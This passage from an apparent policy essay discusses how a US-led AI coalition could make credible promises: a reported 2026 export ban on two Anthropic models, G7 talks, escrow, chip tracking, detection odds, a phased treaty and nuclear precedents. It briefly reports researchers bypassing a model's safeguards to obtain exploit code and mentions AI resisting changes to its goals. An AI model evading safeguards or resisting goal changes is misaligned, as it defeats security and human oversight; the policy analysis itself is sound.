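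A foreclosure guarantee, the alternative to a costly signal, would make trampling impossible. The United States might build AI that cannot design overwhelming new weapons, or that refuses to. Nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably. Other countries would also have to check that known systems are harmless and that no secret ones exist. Even a harmless system might help invent something dangerous or build a less restricted successor. Guaranteeing the behaviour of every later generation could mean making AI resist changes to its goals, but the ability to change those goals is one of the main protections against accidents.

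Patell and Guest suggest some smaller steps that the government could take soon. It could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could insist on being told about secret AI weapons programmes and consulted before a first strike. These requirements would need careful drafting. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an automated attack might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. The president would lose some secrecy and freedom of action under these steps. They could also backfire, because rivals might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are close.

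The more ambitious measures would require the United States to give up much more. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or set up a system that would automatically lock or destroy important American assets if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up sovereignty like this today, and they are not sure that it should. A stake of chips abroad small enough for Congress to approve may also be too small to restrain a state with powerful AI, and that state might be able to take the chips back by force.

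Patell and Guest are most pessimistic when a rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive strategic advantage and that it wants to use it. They are more hopeful if the rival doubts either, because the United States then only has to make it somewhat less afraid. This is plausible, but their aim is to dissuade the rival from starting a war. A rival can decide not to attack and still keep its labs running as insurance. Under the entente strategy, the coalition asks the rival to give up that insurance as well, so the rival would need considerably more reassurance than Patell and Guest have in mind.

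### The access ban of June 2026

In June 2026 America's allies found out how quickly they could lose access to American models. On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets trusted partners look for flaws in their own software.

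On 12 June the US government put both models under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the stated grounds were concern for technologies essential to national security and a disagreement about whether adversaries could use this bypass.

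The action responded to a real danger. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. Since Fable 5 runs on the same system, a serious bypass could have given those abilities to anyone with a subscription. Officials had only just heard of the problem and could not know how serious it was, and every day of delay would have given attackers more time. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of how the government has handled frontier AI, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

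Anthropic disputes that this bypass was dangerous. In its tests, older and weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It also says Commerce Department testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but its comparison is specific enough for others to repeat. The ban on foreigners also fitted the problem poorly, because an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. It makes more sense if the government feared foreign intelligence services, or foreign labs copying the model.

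### The G7 and "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the ban. In a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, diplomats said several countries raised the ban with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner on 15 June. They discussed letting selected "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies and was still dealing with its security concerns about the model.

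Amodei attended a lunch with the leaders on 17 June. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), citing CNBC's account of the private meeting, reports that he proposed international cooperation on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips, with China excluded. He was therefore recommending the entente strategy's main benefit to governments whose citizens could not use his company's best models that week.

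On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, to warn them quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside computing capacity for government testing. An American company was making these concessions to its own government. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes talks between Anthropic's staff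 and American officials. Nothing in these accounts shows that pressure from the G7 affected the outcome.

Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which of them could have it, and on 1 July the European Commission still hoped to get access through Glasswing, as Axios reported. The EU had signed the Pax Silica declaration only the week before.

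The trusted-partner idea survived in a form that offered the G7 little. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early August the administration completed a framework under which the government reviews the most advanced models for 30 days before release, and "trusted partners" can get early access. It kept the text private, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. By September, when The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* appeared, "trusted partner" was the name of a programme for companies.

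That month the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute had been testing leading models before release under voluntary agreements with the labs. Britain was also a founding signatory of Pax Silica. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

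The White House reversed this decision within weeks, after a British minister lobbied against it, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain therefore regained its access by lobbying, and no published rule guarantees that it will keep it. As of 13 October, nobody outside the process knew whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). There is no public sign that the talks in Évian produced an agreement.

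### What the ban did to trust

The ban is evidence of how the American government acts when a promise to foreigners would conflict with a sudden security worry. Washington acted three days after the release, gave no notice, and made no exception for allies. But it did not break a conditional promise, because it had not offered any country Fable 5 in return for a concession, and most of the affected users were ordinary customers. A conditional offer would carry more diplomatic weight, which might have led Washington to warn or exempt the recipients.

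Some people who have worked on American technology policy think the damage was serious. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said the government's willingness to remove the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from all foreign use showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the AI exports programme. Downloaded open-weight models may be worse, but the US government cannot switch them off. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Saif Khan, formerly of the Commerce Department, said he expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models a little more than before.

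Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the ban with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Cameron Kerry was acting secretary of commerce at the time. When President Obama said that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, people in other countries concluded that it applied to them, and European customers started looking for alternatives to American companies. The government later declassified a great deal and added safeguards for foreigners. Even so, the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. If the comparison holds, restoring access after 19 days repaired only part of the damage.

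There is still little evidence of a lasting effect. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded projects for national AI in some 46 countries, but many of those governments had wanted more independence long before June. Omran Sharaf, a senior official of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that it was "too early to tell" what the ban would mean. Governments also kept signing American declarations in the weeks after the ban, although signing a non-binding text requires very little trust.

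The ban should lower estimates of p most for benefits that the leader delivers remotely and can stop at once. It is weaker evidence about money or chips already delivered. How the recipient uses the model also matters. Losing a coding assistant for 19 days is a nuisance, but a cyber-defence agency might not be able to go that long without the model.

### Doubts that come from inside the United States

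Other countries would have reason to doubt the promise even if they trusted the current president completely, because another president will take over. In the repeated game, suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a new government will end the cooperation, whatever the present one does. The discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the total value of future cooperation worth 10 a year falls from 90 to about 43. That is less than the 50 gained by cheating, so the risk that a successor will break the promise gives the present government a reason to break it first.

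In a recent example, the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in 2025, which ended its predecessor's offer to double some countries' chip caps in return for aligning with the United States.

Policy can change just as fast under one president. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts how President Trump delayed an order on voluntary reporting for advanced models, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. A few weeks later he issued a slimmer version, dated 2 June, which stated that it created no compulsory licensing. Ten days after that, his government banned foreigners from using two models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the whole approach volatile. Some of these changes may reflect officials learning about a technology that surprised them, which is better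 than stubbornness, but they make it hard for a foreign government to plan.

Most of these decisions also came from the executive branch alone. The Center for American Progress objects that the president has taken control of frontier model releases without explicit authority from Congress, and under rules the public can't read. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure and court review. Those protections would also benefit foreign governments, which can't easily find out at present which standard a model has failed or when a restriction will end.

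The legal basis for the June ban is uncertain. American export law covers the release of controlled technology to foreigners, but regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, someone who sends Fable 5 a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, so calling this a release is a considerable stretch. If it isn't a release, the Commerce Department had no authority to cut off foreign nationals living in the United States. The department could reply that remote users can distil the model by training another model on its answers. A firm legal limit on such bans would make American promises of access more believable, but it would also remove a tool the government might need in an emergency.

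An act of Congress would be harder to reverse than an executive order, but not impossible, and Congress may not want to pass one. A president who offers money and access to models and chips can probably provide some of the access alone, but Congress would have to appropriate any large sum of money. The recipient therefore has to judge which parts of the package the president can deliver.

Private ownership also gives other nations reason to doubt the promise. The US government has shown that it can stop a company from supplying foreigners, but giving a foreign ministry ten years of access depends on the company too, which must agree to provide the service, keep enough computing capacity free, and stay in business. The company may also retire the model, raise the price, or come into conflict with its own government. The Defense Department has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February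 2026, so a country that relied on Claude would have to follow that dispute as well as its own relations with Washington.

A rival may not care about the distinction between company and state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, a promise of restraint from the White House will not reassure them unless it also covers what American labs do on their own.

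Private ownership does have one advantage for friendly countries, though. American AI companies lose money when a ban cuts off their foreign customers, so they have a reason to argue for restoring access. In June, Anthropic's staff went through the technical evidence with officials line by line while the foreign users waited for the result.

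## Ways to make both sides keep the bargain

No foreign government could force Washington to lift the June ban. Negotiators have several ways to give recipients more leverage over the leader. They also need ways to stop a recipient from taking the benefits while secretly continuing a forbidden programme.

### Devices that bind the leader

A ratified treaty is the most familiar way to hold both sides to a bargain. In the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so it carries more weight with later presidents than an executive order. But most treaties let a party leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) notes that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, and that the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. A treaty makes a breach more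 embarrassing and usually gives the other side some warning, but it cannot compel a powerful state to stay.

The leader can also deliver part of the benefit before the recipient does anything. In the earlier example, the state is offered a benefit of 100, complying costs it 20, and its outside option is worth 30, so it accepts if its trust in the promise, p, exceeds 0.5. If the leader delivers 40 first and promises 60 later, the state risks nothing by signing, but it may then take the 40 and leave. Complying brings it another 60p − 20, while leaving brings 30, so it complies only if p exceeds 0.83. A large advance therefore makes the offer easier to accept but the condition harder to enforce. Small instalments reduce this problem.

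In escrow, a third party holds an asset and releases it under agreed rules. The leader might deposit money with a bank in a neutral country, and the bank would pay it to the recipient if an arbitration panel found that the leader had broken its promise. In the repeated game described earlier, a leader that gains 50 by cheating and values future cooperation at 36 breaks its promise. A deposit of more than 14 would make cheating a net loss for the leader.

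Escrow fails if the leader can pressure the bank or the panel, and the United States has a lot of influence over banks that deal in dollars. The deposit also has to keep its value as the leader grows richer, and a model in escrow would be out of date within months.

If the leader builds data centres in the recipient's country, the recipient can seize them if the leader breaks the agreement. This threat restrains the leader only if it needs those data centres for its own work. The threat also conflicts with the leader's wish to control exported chips, because a government gains little by seizing chips that stop working without a certificate from the US government. Scher and colleagues mention a licence that several parties must keep renewing. Either side could then disable the chips by refusing to renew it, and neither could run them alone.

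Joint ownership gives the recipient a shareholder's legal rights. These bind the company but not the leader's government, which the recipient may have more reason to fear. Foreign shareholders in Anthropic could not have reversed the June ban and would have shared the losses from it.

The leader would find it hard to ignore a vote on deployment if the system could not run without keys held by several states. But it could still train another model elsewhere, or use a model inside its own labs and agencies without officially deploying it. The agreement would therefore have to count internal use as deployment, and inspectors would have to check the leader's data centres as closely as the recipient's.

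### Devices that bind the recipient

The recipient can start by declaring its data centres. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and require an update at least every 90 days. Declarations make cheating easier to prove. Inspectors who find an unregistered data centre don't have to work out what it was used to train, because the failure to declare it is already a breach.

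Chip tracking helps check the declarations. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording every transfer in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. The registry would identify the last holder of a missing chip, and random audits would test whether the records were accurate. Auditors could also send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply, since a reply from a chip in the wrong country would arrive slightly late.

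Tracking works best for new chips from cooperative manufacturers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the registry would miss these. It would also miss chips China makes for itself unless Beijing agreed to include them.

Inspectors then have to establish what the known chips are doing and whether there are others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which states could start on with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical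 methods until engineers have made substantial progress on them. Recipients also have reason to worry about spying, because an inspector who can examine a model closely may be able to steal it.

If inspectors find a breach, the leader can withdraw benefits in stages. It might delay the next shipment of chips, then restrict access to its models, and cancel everything only if the breach continues. If the leader's only penalty is to cancel everything, it will hesitate to do so over a minor breach such as a late declaration, and it will have nothing left to threaten afterwards. However, staged withdrawal has little effect if the recipient has other suppliers.

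### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a recipient gains 40 by cheating if nobody detects it and loses 60 if somebody does. If q is the chance of detection, its expected gain from cheating is:

40 × (1 − q) − 60 × q = 40 − 100q

Either side can expect to lose by cheating if the probability of being caught, q, is greater than the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. For example, if the penalty is 1.5 times the gain, q must be greater than 0.4.

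This assumes that the leader punishes every breach it detects. If it punished only half of them, perhaps to protect a trade deal, q would have to exceed 0.8. False accusations also weaken deterrence. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state 10% of the time and it suffered the same penalty, it would lose 6 on average, and q would have to exceed 0.46.

The same formula applies to the leader, which may have much more to gain from breaking the agreement. If it would gain 500 and the penalty were still 60, q would have to exceed 0.89. Better inspections alone are therefore unlikely to restrain a state that expects a decisive strategic advantage.

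*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by two rival AI powers. In the main example, each side values the pause at 2.5, a successful secret restart at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A 32% chance of detecting the restart in time is enough to deter it, because a side that cheated would gain 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if it were caught in time. These values are assumptions, and a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so deterrence offers limited reassurance if a single success could be disastrous.

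Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. Both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years, overtaking through a secret restart would take only 5.74 months. Inspectors would then have to search about twice as intensively for the same chance of finding it in time. With Gan's assumed costs, the pause is sustainable for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. A long agreement may therefore need to limit how many chips each side has, as well as how it uses them.

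### Whether inspectors could reach that figure

Nobody has measured how often inspectors would catch a hidden training run, because no such inspections exist yet, but there is better evidence on how large a data centre must be for outsiders to notice it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. It cites a test in which a program for recognising data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

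Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). If a government did this in an ordinary data centre, the chance of detection would surely exceed 0.4. A determined government might build underground, or generate its own electricity to keep the site off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

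Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a thorough search of ownership records would still leave on the order of a million of the world's about 20 million AI chips unaccounted for. They therefore cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Several weak detection methods can add up to a strong one. If satellites, interviews and whistleblowers each had an independent 20% chance of exposing a hidden site, there would be a 49% chance that at least one would succeed. But a government that frightens its staff into silence could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. A 40% overall chance of detecting a large hidden training run seems plausible today, though nobody has tested this judgement.

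### Why more efficient training makes cheating easier

Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years at the slowest of these rates, or fewer than 170 in one year at the fastest. A government might also spread the training across many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor.

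A lower limit on training is harder to enforce because a site too small for satellites to recognise could break it. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, slightly below what developers used for some leading models of 2025. By their figures, 1,000 H100 chips could reach that limit in 12 days, and 100 could reach it in about four months.

The effect of greater efficiency depends on what the recipient has promised. If it agreed never to build a model as capable as today's best, greater efficiency makes cheating easier every year. If it agreed only to stay well behind the leader, a secret programme would have to narrow the gap while the leader kept advancing, which would probably still take a large site.

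One response is to restrict research into more efficient training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such limits. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work, which may be feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

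Inspectors would find it even harder to verify that a state had deleted a model. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, so someone could keep a copy on a portable drive. An agreement is easier to enforce if it stops a dangerous model from being trained in the first place.

### A phased agreement in four steps

Phasing breaks the bargain into smaller exchanges, so neither side has to trust the other with everything at once. The example below is for a rival with its own frontier labs, and its details are illustrative. It starts with disclosure and then moves to limits, like the staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch for the United States and China.

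| Step | What the rival does and holds back | What the leader does and holds back | Rival's loss if the leader stops here | Leader's loss if the rival stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure (six months) | Declares its large data centres but keeps its labs running | Declares its own and opens access to hosted models, but keeps its chips and money | Some secrecy, though satellites could already see most large sites | A few months of model access |
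| 2. Freeze (one year) | Stops large training runs and admits inspectors, but keeps its research teams together | Delivers some chips and puts money in escrow, but keeps its shares and votes | Up to a year of progress, partly offset by the escrow money | The chips already delivered |
| 3. Run-down (one year) | Moves its chips to monitored sites and its researchers to other work, but keeps the chips | Hands over shares and moves some of its own computing to a third country, but keeps sole control of deployment | Its research teams, which might take a year to rebuild | The shares and the cost of the move |
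| 4. Settlement (no end date) | Closes its frontier programme and gives up surplus chips, but may leave after giving notice | Grants a binding vote on deployment and a continuing supply of benefits, but keeps its labs | Its chance of catching up for many years | Sole control of deployment |

Either side can withdraw during the first two steps without much harm. If the leader cheats during the freeze, the rival can restart its training runs within weeks. The last step has no end date because the rival would have nothing more to gain by complying once the leader had delivered all the benefits.

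The third step is the most vulnerable to a sudden gain in the leader's capability. Suppose the leader discovers a training method that will give it a decisive advantage within six months. At this step, the rival needs a year to rebuild its teams and cannot yet vote to stop the leader. It has shares and escrow money, but they may matter little to a state that can dictate terms. The rival is technically even weaker in the fourth step, but by then it can block deployment, provided its vote can be physically enforced.

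The leader could reduce this danger by granting the vote before the run-down begins and suspending its own large training runs until the run-down ends. The vote should lapse if the rival resumes training. Otherwise, the rival could restart its labs and keep its veto. Inspectors would also have to work inside the leader's labs, because a breakthrough there might not be visible from outside. If the leader refused all of this, the rival would have to rely on the leader's goodwill for a year.

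### Who could act against the leader

An international agency could investigate complaints and publish its findings, but it would depend on its members to impose penalties, and the leader would probably be the most powerful member. The agency might be most useful for deciding when an escrow bank pays out, because the leader would already have handed the money to the bank.

Recipients that supply the leader's chip industry have more leverage. Koopmanschap and Barten list the chokepoints in the supply chain. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this concentration as a way to track chips, but suppliers could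 also agree to suspend deliveries if the leader broke its promises.

Cutting off the leader's supply of new chips could have a large but gradual effect. If the leader's computing power normally doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, after a year it would have a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. It would still have its existing chips, which might be enough if it were already close to a decisive advantage. The leader could also retaliate, since Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support and ASML's machines contain American parts.

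A country with no chip industry would need the suppliers to act on its behalf. They might do so if they had agreed in advance to suspend exports after a breach against any member. Otherwise, it is hard to imagine the Netherlands giving up its largest export customers because a poorer country had lost access to a model.

A rival could respond faster, by restarting its own programme or attacking the leader's. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which countries hold back because others could sabotage their AI projects. They think this scenario would be stable only if countries could see one another's projects and had a good chance of disrupting them. Hidden or well-protected data centres would weaken the threat, and sabotage could start a war. A rival would also act for its own reasons, so most recipients could not count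 on it to enforce promises made to them.

For friendly recipients, a pact among suppliers therefore seems the most promising of the three, as long as they form it while the leader still needs them. A rival would probably trust its own ability to retaliate more than any agency or pact.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would bind the two AI leaders, the United States and China. Both countries would stop large training runs, move their AI chips into monitored facilities and accept each other's inspectors. Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

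When both leaders stop training, each has a reason to comply that is missing when only the recipient stops. If one resumed, the other could too, and both would again face the danger that made them sign. The draft also adds formal penalties, including extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, it permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The parties would promise not to retaliate against a justified action, but a nuclear-armed state under attack might well break that promise.

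An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. If it approved a surprise inspection, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But either leader could veto an inspection of its own territory, which would give both an important protection against formal enforcement. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for inspections blocked this way.

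A state that wanted to leave would also have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues discuss stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, including kill switches that would let each leader permanently shut off the other's clusters, and placing data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them.

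Under the draft, other states that joined could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while those that stayed out would face a presumption of refusal. The draft gives the United States and China strong means of holding each other to the bargain, but it gives other states very little power over either of them. Members outside the Council could not vote on amendments, which would take effect once the United States and China agreed. If a smaller member accused the United States of breaking the rules, the Council would need American consent to impose a penalty.

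## What earlier nuclear technology bargains delivered

Strategists borrowed much of the design of these AI offers from nuclear history. Amodei cites Atoms for Peace, Zelikow and colleagues want an updated version of it, and Aschenbrenner prefers the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Governments have made nuclear bargains since the 1950s, so we have a record of who received what and who kept their commitments.

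### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The United States no longer had a monopoly to protect, because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, but it never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described. Instead, the United States made agreements with individual countries, trained their scientists, and supplied research reactors and fuel.

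Other suppliers did the same, often for reasons that had little to do with preventing the spread of weapons. The Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann lists closer alliances, less influence for adversaries and better access to oil as motives.

Recipients promised to use the help peacefully and usually accepted inspections of whatever they received, but did not have to open their other nuclear facilities. The United States did not require inspections of all a customer's nuclear facilities until 1978, according to Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporters agree on common rules, followed in 1992.

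India took advantage of the early terms. Canada had supplied it with a research reactor, and the United States with heavy water to run it. Both required a promise of peaceful use but no international inspections. India used plutonium from this reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

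This result is open to question because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, so that ambition may partly explain the agreements. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues published responses to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010). Kroenig's research links the spread of weapons to a narrower category of "sensitive" help, meaning bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. If that is the real danger, a supplier can share a good deal of other technology as long as it withholds those items.

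Miller instead asked whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to seek weapons. He lists 28 countries that had built or were building power reactors and did not pursue a bomb between 1945 and 2009. An energy programme came before a weapons programme in only five cases. Of those five, only Argentina had a working power reactor when its weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

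In any given year between 1954 and 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25% for a country without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the figures were 0.51% with a reactor and 0.20% without one. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, and once Miller allowed for this, he found no statistically significant link between reactors and weapons programmes. He acknowledges that weapons programmes are so rare that his tests could easily miss a modest effect.

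Miller offers two reasons why nuclear power stations might restrain a government even though they make a bomb technically easier to build. The first is that intelligence agencies and inspectors watch countries with reactors closely. In the 1970s, American officials used this scrutiny to block or restrict sales of enrichment and plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. By contrast, Iraq, which had no power reactors, acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s largely without outsiders noticing. The second reason is that sanctions hurt countries with reactors more, because many depend on foreign fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

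Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor, and Miller leaves out research reactors like the one India used. Together, their results suggest that sharing know-how is dangerous because the recipient keeps it, while a power station that needs imported fuel gives the supplier lasting leverage. A hosted AI model resembles the power station, and training methods or downloadable weights resemble the know-how.

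### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT turned these separate deals into a general rule. Stafford and Trager describe how the terms changed during the negotiations. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of a treaty to stop nuclear weapons spreading to new countries. Other governments, including the superpowers' own allies, objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The superpowers had to take them seriously because American intelligence had judged some of the objecting countries capable of building a bomb within a decade.

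From the second half of 1967, the superpowers made concessions in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV affirmed all members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Article VI committed them to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. In return, every member except the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

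Nearly every state has joined the treaty, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although Stafford and Trager estimate that about 40 could build them. It is hard to know how much of this restraint resulted from the offer of civilian technology, because many countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them or feared sanctions. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States did not see the treaty as a trade, since it had made no commitment to help members and kept helping some states that stayed outside. Stafford and Trager reply that the other states would not have accepted the treaty without Article IV. They also cite Rebecca Gibbons's finding that some countries joined later because, after India's 1974 test, suppliers had made membership a condition of civilian help. If she is right, the offer worked better once it was limited to members.

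The non-nuclear states' main complaint is about Article VI, which has no deadline and no penalty. The superpowers' arsenals kept growing after the treaty took effect in 1970, and the world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. It had fallen to about 12,000 by 2025, but none of the five recognised nuclear states had disarmed. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Historians in a 2015 H-Diplo/ISSF forum question the popular account of the NPT as a grand bargain that the nuclear states betrayed, noting that the superpowers cooperated on it for their own reasons. That may explain why disarmament was slow, but it would hardly satisfy a government that had given up the option of building a bomb.

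Article IV caused disputes as well. Suppliers restricted sales of enrichment and plutonium technology because they worried that a member could use the right to civilian technology as cover for a weapons programme. Many developing countries complained that the restrictions took away part of what the treaty had promised them. The treaty had not settled how close to a bomb a member could legally get, and Iran defended its enrichment plants as an exercise of its right to civilian technology. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme, carrying out what the Belfer Center (2025), a Harvard research centre, calls long-standing threats.

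### The 1994 deal with North Korea

The deal most like an offer to a determined AI developer is the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994. North Korea was an NPT member, but IAEA analysts had concluded that it had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and Washington was considering military action. The text, which the IAEA circulated as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, set out a sequence of exchanges:

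| Promise | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme | Within one month, under IAEA monitoring | Held at the five named facilities until December 2002 |
| Fuel oil from the United States and its partners | 500,000 tons a year until the first new reactor was ready | Irregular at first, steadier from 1997, stopped in late 2002 |
| Two light-water reactors | About 2,000 megawatts in total, with a target date of 2003 | First concrete in August 2002, cancelled in 2006 |
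| Normal relations | Fewer trade barriers within three months, then liaison offices and ambassadors | Some sanctions eased, but no liaison offices opened |
| American assurance against nuclear threats or attack | Formal, with no date | Still in dispute in 2002 |
| Full inspection of North Korea's nuclear history | Before the key nuclear parts of the reactors arrived | Never happened |
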